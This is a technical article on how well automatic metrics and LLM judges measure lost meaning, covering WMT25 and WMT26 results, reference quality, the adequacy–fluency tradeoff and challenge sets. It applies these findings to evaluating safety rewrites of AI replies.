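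Lavie and colleagues offer several possible reasons and say the result needs more analysis. They had chosen difficult source texts, and the segments were paragraphs instead of sentences, so there were fewer to score in each language pair. The languages and the quality of the translations also varied more than before. To check whether SPA was responsible, they recalculated the system-level results with ordinary pairwise accuracy, but this changed little. Some translation systems had probably been tuned to COMET-like metrics, and leaving those systems out raised COMET-22 to 0.770, still a little below chrF.

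The comparison between chrF and GPT-4.1 is also uneven, because chrF had a human reference and GPT-4.1 did not. TASER, an entry built on OpenAI's o3 model, scored 0.549 at segment level with the reference and 0.499 without it. That difference of 0.05 is equal to most of the gap between GPT-4.1 and chrF.

Safety rewrites have no human reference, so they more closely resemble the two language pairs without one, English–Italian and English–Maasai. On those pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 0.725 at system level and 0.496 at segment level. Another LLM judge, GEMBA-v2, did slightly better, with 0.764 and 0.512. Two language pairs are not much evidence, but they suggest that 0.85 is optimistic for a team without references.

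### WMT26 and small open models

The WMT26 findings paper (Lavie, Hanneman and others, October 2026), subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", used a new segment-level measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson, which DiIanni and Deutsch introduced in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*. It takes pairs of translations of the same segment and correlates the differences in the metric's scores with the differences in the human scores. A metric is now judged on how well its scores reflect the size of the difference in quality, as well as on which translation it scores higher.

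*Hy-MT3* reproduces results for the eight language pairs that the organisers treated as priorities:

| Metric | Segment level (Pairwise Difference Pearson) | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, LLM judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The leader at each level was now an LLM judge that worked without a reference. It is hard to say why LLM judges improved so much on single segments, because the models were newer but the segment-level measure, the human annotation method, some of the languages and the references had also changed. According to the task description for WMT26 (2026), the new references were either post-edited machine translations or synthetically generated and selected, while earlier ones were human translations from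 scratch.

chrF did better at system level than COMET-22 again. A team with a decent reference could therefore still learn something from counting characters, even in 2026.

Small open models are useful for safety layers because the texts are often private. A company may not want to send a flagged reply about someone's medication or mental health to another company's model for scoring. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, tested open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, using one prompt to get a score, MQM error marks and a corrected translation. These models agreed with human judges at system level better than traditional neural metrics and fine-tuned models did. However, one WMT26 entry based on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.510 at segment level, well below chrF.

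### Finding the error itself

Under the protocol for safety rewrites, judges mark each loss, and a metric that could do the same would be more useful than one that gives only a number. WMT25 tested how well programs could highlight errors and label them minor or major. The organisers used F1 to compare the highlighted characters with those a human judge had marked, giving half credit when the place was right but the severity was wrong.

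The best entry, GemSpanEval, averaged 13.5% across the 16 language pairs. On the 14 pairs that had two human judges, the second judge scored 47.5% against the first. GemSpanEval highlighted relatively little text. About 28% of what it highlighted was right, counted in characters, but it found only 11% of what the judge had marked. Another entry, AIP, found 20%, but only about 10% of what it highlighted was right.

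The human average combines very different scores across language pairs. In English–Maasai, where judges often marked whole segments as errors, the second judge scored 93%. In English–Chinese, the second judge scored only 12.3%, against 8.9% for the best program. Disagreement between judges about where an error begins and ends, or whether it is an error at all, therefore explains part of the programs' low score. But it can't explain all of it, because in English–Ukrainian the second judge scored 36.9% and no program scored above 9%.

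The AIP team let its models mark missing content by inserting an empty tag where it should have been. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) counts 561,481 marked errors in the WMT26 human evaluation, but none has an error category, so the data will not show how well programs find omissions.

Omissions are easier to detect in a safety rewrite in one respect, because the evaluator can list the units of the original reply that the rewrite should keep and ask an LLM judge whether each one is still there. The judge then doesn't have to find what is missing on its own. WMT has not tested this method, and its F1 scores may underestimate how well it would work.

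### When the reference is wrong

Lavie and colleagues also looked at what happened when the reference was poor. At WMT25, judges scored the human references alongside the machine translations. The reference ranked first outright in five language pairs but near the middle in three others, for example between 11th and 13th of 19 in English–Chinese.

When references were poor rather than good, average system-level agreement with human judges fell by 0.152 for chrF, 0.151 for BLEU and 0.163 for YiSi-1. It fell by only 0.043 for COMET-22, which also uses the source. Several LLM judges that used no reference improved, some by nearly 0.2, so reference quality can't explain their gains. The three pairs with poor references were translations into Russian, Chinese and German, which small language models probably handle better than Icelandic or Estonian. If so, the switch to easier languages may have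 hidden some of the harm that poor references did to the overlap metrics.

Poor references are also becoming more common, at least relative to the systems they are used to evaluate. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found in *REBEAL* that the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in WMT's 2022 and 2023 MQM data, but in none of the three pairs in the 2024 data.

They then tested the effect directly by keeping each translation the same, damaging its reference in one of seven ways, and recording how the score changed. One kind of damage added a neighbouring sentence with no basis in the source to the reference. This lowered the translation's chrF score by an average of 13.0 points out of 100. The MetricX-24 score worsened by 7.2 points on its 25-point scale, even though that metric can also use the source.

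Using the original reply as the reference for a safety rewrite has much the same effect, because the original contains the text the rewriter was meant to remove.

The paracetamol reply shows the size of the problem. Under the policy that bars dose figures, the first sentence has to go and the two warnings should stay. One rewriter deletes the first sentence and keeps the rest word for word. Another keeps the dose but deletes the warning about cold remedies. Every word sequence in both rewrites also appears in the original, apart from punctuation, so p₁ to p₄ are all 1 and only the brevity penalty matters. The original has 28 words, the first rewrite 16 and the second 21. Their BLEU scores are

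e^(1 − 28/16) = 0.47 and e^(1 − 28/21) = 0.72

The rewrite that leaks the dose and omits a warning scores much higher. To fix this, an annotator who has already marked the units can delete those marked "remove" from the reference before scoring, much as WMT26 used post-edited references.

| Rewrite | BLEU against the original reply | BLEU against the edited reference |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the dose, keeps both warnings | 0.47 | 1.00 |
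| Keeps the dose, deletes the cold-remedy warning | 0.72 | 0.39 |

The edited reference ranks the two correctly, but with the dose removed, the next sentence tells people under 50kg that they "may need less" without saying less than what. A person should fix this before using the text as a reference. Otherwise, a rewrite that is just as confusing will get a perfect BLEU score. A good paraphrase would still score badly against the fixed reference, so an embedding metric or LLM judge is a better choice for rewriters that change a lot of wording.

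### Subjects the metrics have not seen

Specialist subjects that are hard for ordinary judges can also be hard for metrics. Lavie and colleagues warn that trained metrics do worse in domains missing from their training data. These metrics also tend to repeat patterns in that data, for instance by giving low scores to any translation into a language if most of the training translations into it were poor.

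A metric trained on ratings of news translation could show a similar bias when scoring safety rewrites. If a rewrite replaces a specific dose with a smooth, general sentence, the metric might still score it well because smooth sentences usually received good ratings in training. LLM judges have not learned from these ratings in the same way, but they can still lack the subject knowledge to recognize that a change matters.

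Testing the metric on the traffic it will score would show how closely it follows human judges there. A team could have two qualified people mark the same few hundred rewrites in each subject, then check whether the metric agrees with one of them as closely as they agree with each other. It should report results for medicine and chemistry separately, because a good average could otherwise come entirely from everyday topics, where the metric is already strong and a mistake does less harm.

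### Choosing between rewriters

Automatic scores are fairly good evidence of which of two rewriters loses less harmless content on average. The best LLM judges reached an SPA of about 0.85 at WMT25 and 0.92 at WMT26. Random errors on single replies tend to cancel out when scores are averaged over hundreds of replies, provided the metric doesn't favour one rewriter's style.

Those figures probably still overstate how well a metric can choose between two versions of the same rewriter. WMT's systems range from excellent to very poor, and the pairs that are easy to rank raise the average, as D did in the example. A developer who has changed one line of a prompt is probably comparing two versions that are close in quality, like B and C.

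Showing the judge both texts at once may help when they are close in quality. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), Wu, Troshin and colleagues had language models compare every pair of candidate translations. On about 200 paragraphs each of English–Chinese and English–Russian from WMT25, the resulting rankings matched the human ranking much better than any metric that scored translations one at a time.

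If one option has clearly better automatic scores and human judges agree after checking a smaller sample, the team can reasonably choose it. If the scores are close, human judges should decide.

### Catching one damaged reply

A team may also want to use automatic scores to stop a badly damaged rewrite before it reaches the user. The evidence that they can do this is much weaker, even when the damage is severe. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could identify catastrophic translations, meaning those a judge had scored below 10 out of 100. For each metric, they used the cut-off that worked best on the same data, which no one could know in advance.

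In English–Serbian, where some systems had written in the wrong alphabet, GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 74%, compared with 86% for a second human judge, 42% for COMET-22 and 17% for chrF. In English–Russian, no program scored above 16%, but the second judge scored only 13%. Programs can catch some failures that are obvious to everyone, but they have no consistent standard to match when people disagree about which replies are ruined.

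Choosing between good candidates is also hard. The Tencent team had ten annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text, and compared their preferences with those of a panel of experts. TransRubric agreed with the experts on 59.9% of pairs, while the annotators agreed with them on 54.7% on average, even though the experts had started from the annotators' scores, which should have raised the annotators' agreement. TransRubric's scores were also much more consistent, varying by 3.3 points when it repeated the task, compared with 15.6 points between people. But consistent scores can still be wrong, and on this evidence TransRubric would make the wrong choice in about two pairs out of five.

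WMT26 introduced a task that is closer to what a safety team needs. Programs had to decide whether a translation was free of errors, so that someone could publish it without further checks, and they could not use a reference. A segment counted as error-free if its human score was at least 85 and the judge had marked no errors. The organisers scored the programs with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels no better than chance:

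MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and TN are correct positive and negative labels, and FP and FN are incorrect ones. MCC is useful when one kind of text is rare, as damaged rewrites may be. In the earlier example, the layer left 950 of 1,000 replies intact and damaged 50. A program that labels every reply intact would be 95% accurate but catch none of the damaged replies, and its MCC would be 0 by convention. A program that catches 40 of the 50 damaged replies and wrongly flags 95 intact ones would be only 89.5% accurate, but its MCC would be 0.45.

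Most metrics produce a score, so someone has to choose a cut-off below which a text counts as damaged. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) shows that two systems can be equally good at separating good translations from bad ones across all possible cut-offs, while one gets much worse if the chosen cut-off is slightly off. Because WMT26 used a new annotation method, Garland and Berger could not be sure that a cut-off from older data would still work, so they looked for a system that performed close to its best over a wide range of cut-offs, even if its best result was slightly lower. A safety team has the same problem whenever it changes the policy or the rewriter, and should recheck its cut-off each time.

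A program like the one in the example would be a poor automatic gate. If the layer sent the original reply whenever the program flagged a rewrite as damaged, it would undo 95 good rewrites along with 40 bad ones, and it could release content that the rewrites were meant to remove. The program would be more useful for choosing which replies people check. At 6.3 minutes each, checking the 135 flagged replies would take about 14 hours, compared with 105 hours for all 1,000. The other ten damaged replies would be among the 865 that the program passed, and a random sample of 100 of those would contain only about one damaged reply.

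## Why meaning and fluency need separate scores

Badly damaged rewrites are hard to catch partly because, like the one-line paracetamol answer, they can read well. A single quality score mixes how much meaning a text keeps with how well it reads. Combining the two did little harm when machine translation was poor, because bad translations were usually bad in both ways, but it matters more now that systems write well.

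### Why the two pull apart

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, argue that a translation system can improve both accuracy and naturalness (roughly, adequacy and fluency) up to a point, after which improving one worsens the other. In their example, the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" makes clear that the teacher is a woman. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits this fact, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd.

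The formal argument has four steps:

1. A system's accuracy is its average score from a metric that compares each translation with the source, a reference or both.
2. Naturalness is a property of the system's whole output. Imagine everything the system writes in one pile and ordinary text in the target language in another. The system is perfectly natural if nobody can reliably tell the piles apart. Otherwise its naturalness is −D, where D is a statistical distance between them.
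3. For any level of naturalness n, let A(n) be the highest accuracy that any system can reach while staying at least that natural.
4. Raising n rules out some systems and adds none, so A(n) can stay level or fall, but it can't rise.

If A(n) were constant, there would be no tradeoff, but the output of some maximally accurate system would have to match ordinary text exactly. Flamich and colleagues think this is very unlikely, because a translator's output depends on the source texts and their language, while natural English should be the same whatever language someone is translating from.

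They also prove that if D is convex, as many common distance measures are, each further gain in naturalness loses at least as much accuracy as the previous gain of the same size. Suppose you pick between two systems at random for each text. The mixture's accuracy is the average of theirs, and its naturalness is at least the average. The tradeoff curve therefore can't dip below the straight line between the two systems, so it never gets less steep as naturalness rises.

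The proof doesn't show how large the tradeoff between accuracy and naturalness is. Flamich and colleagues expect it to be small between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and larger between German and Japanese. To approximate the curve, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash translate each sentence of the WMT 2024 English–German test set 1,024 times. They then picked the candidates with the best combination of accuracy and naturalness under many different weightings of the two, and the results formed a curve of the predicted shape.

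Human MQM scores from the same year also fit the theory. Among weaker systems, adequacy and fluency rose together. Among the best systems, those with higher adequacy tended to have lower fluency, most clearly in English–German and Japanese–Chinese. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if no top system beats another on both measures, the one with better adequacy must have worse fluency, whatever the cause.

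A safety rewriter has to trade meaning against fluency only when it must remove something, since it can otherwise copy the reply unchanged. Under the policy that bars dose figures, the easiest way to fix the dangling "you may need less" is to write a vague general sentence, which loses the warnings about low body weight and cold remedies. A careful rewriter could keep both by writing "People under 50kg may need a lower dose than other adults" and retaining the warning about cold remedies, so the tradeoff is mild here. It is probably more severe where one sentence mixes barred and permitted content.

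The theory also includes the extreme case of a system that ignores its source and prints random ordinary text. Its output is perfectly natural and completely useless. Similarly, a rewriter that replaced every flagged reply with an unrelated harmless one would get excellent scores for both fluency and safety.

### How often they disagree

Shayegh and colleagues measured the conflict between adequacy and fluency in human judgments. They sorted MQM errors into an adequacy class, which includes mistranslations, omissions and additions, and a fluency class, which includes grammar, spelling and awkward style, and gave each system a penalty for each class. Across five sets of WMT data from 2023 and 2024, the two penalties ranked between 26% and 33% of system pairs in opposite order. In English–German in 2024, the rankings differed for 38 of 136 pairs.

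When adequacy and fluency rank a pair differently, a single score can agree with only one of them. The overall MQM score matched adequacy in 86% of those pairs. It is roughly the sum of the adequacy and fluency penalties, so the penalty that varies more between systems has more influence on the ranking. That variance averaged 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency.

Part of that difference comes from the scoring. In the 2024 English–German data, the average adequacy penalty was 5.63 in segments with adequacy errors, while the average fluency penalty was 2.82 in segments with fluency errors. The rest comes from the choice of systems, which may have differed more in adequacy than in fluency. To isolate this, Shayegh and colleagues divided the variation between systems by the variation within them, which cancels out the effect of heavier penalties. The ratio still averaged 38.5 for adequacy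 and 7.7 for fluency, so the choice of systems mattered too.

### How the choice of systems picks the winning metric

The overall score is also the standard against which WMT tests metrics, so the mix of systems can decide which metric looks best. Suppose a team tests two metrics on six rewriters, where lower penalties are better:

| Rewriter | Meaning penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
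| A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| F | 1 | 10 | 11 |

If the team uses only A, B and C, a metric that measures only meaning ranks all three pairs correctly by total penalty, and a metric that measures only fluency gets all three wrong. With D, E and F, the same two metrics give the reverse results.

Shayegh and colleagues found a milder version of this with real metrics. They built artificial systems by sorting the available translations of each segment by adequacy, giving the best to the first system, the next best to the second, and so on. They then did the same for fluency and combined the two groups, which gave a more even balance between adequacy and fluency. By pairwise accuracy, a large version of CometKiwi ranked first of 13 metrics on the real systems but seventh on the artificial ones, while a MetricX model that the team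 had trained rose from seventh to third.

A worrying result for safety rewriting comes from FluencyX, a metric trained on fluency penalties that takes only the translation as input. Even without the source, it ranked about 70% of real system pairs in the same order as the overall human score. BLEU and chrF, which use reference translations, reached 73% and 74%. FluencyX probably did this well because most systems that are worse in fluency are also worse in adequacy. It may also have learned what text with adequacy errors tends to look like.

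A safety team could make the same mistake with an LLM judge that is given only the rewrite, by taking 70% agreement as modest evidence that the judge can detect lost meaning. Pairs where adequacy and fluency disagree are a better test, and on those FluencyX agreed with adequacy only 22% of the time.

### The balance parameter

In *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, published in September 2026, Shayegh and Kazemi put a number on the mix of systems:

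β = adequacy variance / (adequacy variance + fluency variance)

β is near 1 when the systems differ mostly in adequacy and near 0 when they differ mostly in fluency. In the example above, β is 16/(16 + 1) = 0.94 for rewriters A to C and 0.06 for D to F. For English–German, the variances that Shayegh and colleagues published in 2025 give 0.31/(0.31 + 0.06) = 0.84 for 2023 and 0.24/(0.24 + 0.11) = 0.69 for 2024. The table compares such values with those in the 2026 paper.

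| Data | Adequacy variance (2025 paper) | Fluency variance (2025 paper) | β from these variances | β in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2023 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.84 | Left out |
| Chinese–English 2023 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| English–German 2024 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| English–Spanish 2024 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Japanese–Chinese 2024 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.995 |

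The last two columns differ by more than rounding can explain, so only values from the same paper can be safely compared. Even within the 2026 paper, β varies widely, from 0.23 for English–German in 2021 to 0.93 for the same pair in 2022. A metric that was good at detecting awkward phrasing would have had an advantage in 2021 and lost it in 2022.

Shayegh and Kazemi's remedy is to give some systems more weight than others. The user chooses a target β, and an algorithm finds the most nearly equal weights that reach it. It minimises the sum of the squared weights, with no weight below zero and a total weight of 1. Each pair of systems then counts towards soft pairwise accuracy in proportion to the product of their two weights. All the systems in the test are real, unlike the artificial systems used in 2025.

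Reweighting reduces the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Sixteen equally weighted systems have an effective sample size of 16. If two of them share all the weight equally, it falls to two, and the test provides little evidence about metrics in general. The range of β that avoids this depends on the data. Nearly all the Japanese–Chinese systems differed mainly in adequacy, so reweighting could do little to increase the influence of fluency there.

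Reweighting has other limits. The same β can produce different preferences in different datasets, and the result depends on which errors count as adequacy errors. Metric rankings also remain unstable. They shifted when Shayegh and Kazemi removed one system at a time, even with β held fixed. Changing β reordered the leading metrics in Chinese–English in 2023 but hardly affected their order in English–German in 2024.

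They suggest choosing a target by writing a few pairs of translations in which one is slightly more adequate and the other slightly more fluent, deciding which one the application needs, and adjusting β until the test favours metrics that score the chosen translations higher. If a team evaluating safety rewrites has already had judges mark the kept units, it can more simply test metrics directly against the meaning scores, without balancing them against fluency. The test should still include rewriters that write well but lose content, because otherwise a metric like FluencyX could pass.

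### Readers trust fluent errors

Ordinary readers have the same difficulty as FluencyX. Martindale and Carpuat ran an early experiment on this with 89 people in the United States (*Fluency Over Adequacy*, 2018). Each person read five machine translations and rated their trust in the system before and after seeing a human translation of each. The fourth machine translation was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but misleading for the third.

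Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation, then recovered after the next good one. The misleading translation had no significant effect on trust compared with a good one, even though readers had seen the correct version. But this was a pilot with one example of each kind of error, and nobody checked whether the misled readers had understood the correction. The clumsy translation was also hard to follow, and half of the otherwise careful readers misunderstood it, so the drop in trust may not have been due only to style.

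*Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021) asked professional translators to judge how likely a translation was to match its source without seeing the source. The translators rated 93% of the fluent segments as believable. They had also rated as believable about 22% of the translations that turned out to be inadequate when they later compared them with the sources. In one case, a speaker had said that the negative of the film *Sputnik* escaped a fire because it was downtown. The believable translation said that "putnik" was an interactive film.

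A larger study partly confirmed the 2018 result. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, gave 452 museum visitors Spanish messages with English translations and asked them to pick the picture that matched each message. One message described stepping on letters and signs in many languages, which fit a picture of a decorated floor. The translation had "write" instead of "step on", which fit a picture of a wall of sticky notes.

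Visitors with little or no Spanish did not notice errors of meaning, and they chose the wrong picture more often when the error affected the choice. The type of error had no significant effect on their confidence. Average willingness to use the translator again was 2.81 out of 5 after fluency errors, 2.90 after meaning errors that affected the choice, and 3.00 after meaning errors that didn't. The differences are small, but trust was lower after errors that people could notice, either in the wording or through a wrong answer.

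Those visitors learned after each choice whether they were right, but readers of a safety rewrite usually get no such feedback. Their complaints and satisfaction ratings will therefore tend to reveal clumsy rewrites but can miss an omitted warning.

### When every rewrite is fluent

In the 2021 study, translators labelled only about half of the segments fluent, so clumsy English gave readers some warning that the meaning might be wrong. Rewriters built on language models nearly always write fluently, so their readers don't get that warning.

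Combining meaning and fluency into one score can hide lost meaning. Suppose a team averages the two, each out of 100. The paracetamol rewrite gets close to 0 for meaning and 100 for fluency, so it averages about 50. On the ESA scale, that lies between "flawed" and "good", although the reader has lost every useful detail. If all the rewriters are equally fluent, the average still ranks them correctly by meaning, but it makes them all look better than they are and halves the gaps between them.

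Showing the judge only the rewrite is worse, and a better judge can't fix it. For example, one original reply might be the full three-sentence answer about paracetamol, while another already says only "Follow the recommended dose of paracetamol." If a rewriter returns that sentence for both, it loses the substance of the first reply and nothing from the second, but a judge who sees only the rewrite can't tell the two cases apart. The judge might suspect that a vague answer once contained more, but can't know what was removed.

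### The case for one score

With a single score, developers can simply release the rewriter that scores higher. Two scores often leave the choice open, because one rewriter can preserve more meaning while the other reads better. Separate scales have also worked poorly in machine translation evaluation, where adequacy and fluency scores were so closely related that WMT kept only adequacy in 2017.

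Martindale and Carpuat suggest that adequacy and fluency scores may also correlate because fluency overshadows adequacy in judges' minds. A score labelled "adequacy" would then reflect the judge's impression of overall quality. Flamich and colleagues found that scores that rise together among weak systems can stop doing so among strong ones.

A combined score also depends on a choice about how much meaning matters relative to fluency, and the score alone doesn't show that choice. Suppose rewriter A scores 90 for meaning and 82 for fluency, and rewriter B scores 76 and 98. With equal weights, B wins 87 to 86. If meaning counts for 60%, A wins 86.8 to 84.8. Detoxification studies often multiply the scores instead, which also sets their relative importance without stating it.

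A team can choose a rewriter without combining the two scores. It can set a minimum for fluency, say 80, and pick the rewriter that keeps the most meaning among those that pass, which here is rewriter A. This rule has the same form as A(n), the best accuracy available at a given level of naturalness. Someone still has to choose the minimum, but anyone who disagrees with it can see both scores and apply a different one. For medical or legal replies, the minimum should probably be fairly low, since an awkward sentence with the right warning is more useful than a smooth one without it.

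Scoring fluency separately adds little work, since a small sample should be enough if nearly all the rewrites read well. The fluency judge should see only the rewrite, and a different person should compare it with the original, because someone who has read the original may not notice that the rewrite is hard to follow.

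## What metrics miss when errors are planted on purpose

FluencyX agreed with human judges on about 70% of system pairs without seeing the source, so good agreement doesn't prove that a metric detects lost meaning. A more direct test is to add one controlled error to a good text and check whether the metric gives the damaged version a lower score. Researchers call a collection of such tests a challenge set.

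A metric's correlation with human ratings depends on which errors are in the data. Omissions are fairly rare in translation data, so a metric could fail to detect any omissions and still correlate well. In a challenge set, the researcher plants the errors, and so controls how often each one occurs and knows why the score should fall. In ordinary data, a translation that omits a warning may also be clumsy, and a correlation can't show which fault lowered the score.

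### DEMETR: one change at a time

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) made 35 kinds of change to English translations of sentences from ten languages, producing about 31,000 examples. One example changed the year a consulate was founded from 1979 to 1997. In another, a committee "didn't recommend" a resignation that it had recommended. Other changes replaced or deleted a name, removed a phrase, or added a misleading word, such as "power" before "plants" in a sentence about plants that look best in a natural environment.

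The team classed changes to negation, numbers and names as critical. These are the shares of critical errors for which five of the 14 metrics scored the damaged version lower:

| Metric | Correct on critical errors |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 98.1% |
| COMET | 96.2% |
| chrF | 91.1% |
| COMET-QE, no reference | 84.5% |
| BLEU | 80.3% |

COMET-QE did poorly on changed numbers. When a correct translation was paired with a translation of an unrelated sentence, it scored the correct one higher only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

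The other results look reassuring, but they show only that the score fell, not how far. To measure the size of the fall, Karpinska and colleagues compared it with the fall caused by deleting the whole translation:

z = (score of good version − score of damaged version) / (score of good version − score of empty text)

Across the learned metrics, a wrong number gave a z of 0.004 to 0.07, while repeating the last word four times gave 0.09 to 0.72. BERTScore fell by 0.044 for a wrong number and by 0.33 when the sentence was put in lower case. Negating the sentence had less effect on COMET-QE than swapping two neighbouring words (0.16 against 0.41). A team that flags rewrites scoring below a cut-off would therefore flag many with harmless surface errors before it flagged one with a wrong dose.

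### ACES: when the better version looks less familiar

The two versions of each translation in DEMETR differ only in the planted error, which makes them easy to compare. A safety rewriter may change most of the wording, so the metric has to distinguish changes that preserve the meaning from changes that don't.

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is a harder test, with 36,476 examples covering 68 kinds of error and 146 language pairs. Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. The examples for names and numbers have three levels of difficulty. In one, the reference names Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album. At the easiest level, the two translations are identical except that the incorrect one replaces Madonna with "Garza". At the middle level, the incorrect translation is the reference with the same replacement, and the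 good one is worded slightly differently from the reference. At the hardest level, the good translation says the record "was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though", which looks much less like the reference than the translation with the wrong name does.

Amrhein and colleagues scored each metric with

τ = (correct choices − wrong choices) / (correct choices + wrong choices)

and counted ties as wrong. A τ of 0 means that the metric was right half the time. The table converts τ to the share of correct choices, averaged over the kinds of error in each group.

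| Error group | Average of 24 metrics | BLEU | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 86% | 72% | 92% |
| Addition | 65% | 87% | 68% |
| Real-world knowledge, including antonyms | 64% | 12% | 79% |
| Hallucination, including wrong numbers, names and dates | 62% | 29% | 75% |
| Too general a word | 58% | 7% | 79% |

BLEU scored 7% because it rewards copying the reference's wording. The incorrect version was often the reference with one word changed, while the good version was a paraphrase.

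Of the planted errors, replacing a word with one that is too general, such as "car" with "vehicle", is the most similar to weakening a unit in a safety rewrite, so the 58% average for this group is worrying. But a program chose the replacements from a dictionary database, and not all of them are real errors. One published example replaces "son" with "male offspring", which is awkward but hardly vaguer.

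The 86% for omissions probably overstates how well they are detected. Amrhein and colleagues made the omission and addition examples by translating each sentence twice, once in full and once with a phrase removed. The longer translation is correct in the omission test, and the shorter one in the addition test. A metric that always scored longer texts higher would get every omission right and every addition wrong. COMET-QE tended to do this, with 70% on omissions and 23% on additions. This matters for safety rewrites because a correct rewrite is often shorter than the original.

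*Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 47 metrics from WMT 2022 and 2023 and found no overall winner. It also tried language models from three families as judges, and these did worse than metrics that count overlapping words or characters. Without a reference, every model had a negative τ in every group. Those models are now several generations old, and counting ties as wrong penalizes judges that give round numbers. The result is weak evidence about newer LLM judges, but it is a good reason to run this kind of test on them. The paper also tested whether metrics could locate the error, and the best F1 was 26.9 out of 100.

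### Fluent and irrelevant

At WMT25, research teams submitted challenge sets, metric developers scored them, and the teams analysed the results. Of the four sets Lavie and colleagues describe, the most relevant to safety rewriting is CoDrift, by Tan and colleagues, which has 3,326 examples in three language pairs. Each translation starts faithfully and then continues with fluent text that has no basis in the source. Tan and colleagues varied the length of the added text and how closely it stayed on topic. The metrics CometKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy often gave these translations high scores.

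A rewriter could produce a similar error by keeping the first sentence of a reply and replacing the rest with general remarks about staying safe. These remarks would be on topic and well written, which is presumably why drift is hard to spot.

GAMBIT+ tests for the opposite mistake, where a metric reacts to a difference that shouldn't count. Its source texts mention a person's job without giving their gender, and each has a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise the same. A fair metric should score the two almost equally. UvA-MT's scores differed by more than 100% on average, after normalisation, while the Polycand metrics' scores differed by less than 4%. A test made up only of planted errors would never reveal this mistake.

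A smaller set, MSLC25, included empty texts and texts in the wrong language, and some metrics gave them unexpected scores. The fourth set contains human ratings of translations involving African languages instead of planted errors. WMT26 also invited challenge sets for its task of recognising error-free translations.

### Metrics that cannot see the source

Another way to test an evaluation of metrics is to include one that can't judge whether a translation is accurate. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) calls these sentinel metrics. They are trained on human ratings like other learned metrics, but one is given only the source, another only the reference and a third only the translation. None can check whether a translation matches its source, so all three should rank near the bottom. If one ranks well, the evaluation must be rewarding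 something other than that ability.

WMT25 included two sentinel metrics, one given only the source and the other only the translation. The source-only sentinel came close to last at segment level, as it should. The translation-only sentinel averaged 0.494 over the 14 language pairs with references, above GPT-4.1 (0.489) and CometKiwi (0.484), which were also given the source. It scored higher than all 12 general language models that the organisers used as judges.

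GPT-4.1 may still have used the source, since its system-level score was 0.849, against 0.572 for the sentinel. Like FluencyX, the sentinel could do well because translations with errors of meaning often read badly too. Perrella and colleagues also found that WMT's procedure favoured metrics trained to imitate human ratings and metrics with finely graded scores, which may have put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage. Rankings also depend on how segment-level agreement is measured. When DiIanni and Deutsch compared several measures on earlier WMT data, the translation-only sentinel ranked anywhere from 6th to 16th.

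The result means that a metric could have scored 0.49 at WMT25 without comparing the two texts. Such a score therefore doesn't give a safety team evidence that the metric can detect a missing warning.

Even a metric that receives the source may not use it. Amrhein and colleagues tested this with a German sentence about a manager who fired a female baker. The English reference contained only "the baker", so only the German showed whether "the female baker" or "the male baker" was correct. Several reference-based metrics consistently scored one gender higher, regardless of the gender in the source.

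The problem also occurs within one language. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) studied metrics for summaries, among other things. In almost every setting, simple features that don't measure quality correlated better with human scores than learned metrics did. For ranking summarisation systems by faithfulness, those features included how much of the summary was copied from the source. A metric for safety rewrites could likewise look accurate by measuring copying, if the rewriters that copy more also happen to lose less meaning.

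### Texts that are completely ruined

Metrics may do better when the damage is extreme. In the WMT25 test on catastrophic translations, GPT-4.1 came fairly close to a second human judge for English–Serbian, with an F1 of 74% against 86%. It helps to compare such scores with those of the source-only sentinel, which never sees the translation. The sentinel scored 8% in Serbian but 76% in Egyptian Arabic, about as well as many real metrics.

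The reason is that F1 depends on how common the ruined texts are. If a share p of the texts is ruined and a program flags every text, then

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

About 60% of the Arabic translations were in the wrong variety, so flagging every translation gives an F1 of about 75%. One metric's 76% therefore shows almost no skill, while the second judge's 98% is well above that baseline. In Serbian, ruined translations were rare, so flagging everything would score much lower, and GPT-4.1's 74% shows real skill.

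This result may not carry over to other kinds of damage. Many of the ruined Serbian translations were in the wrong alphabet, which is easy to see. For English–Bhojpuri, where some systems mixed languages, GPT-4.1 reached only 39%, compared with 61% for Claude 4 and 78% for the second judge. A safety rewrite that has lost everything useful will normally still be in the right language and alphabet.

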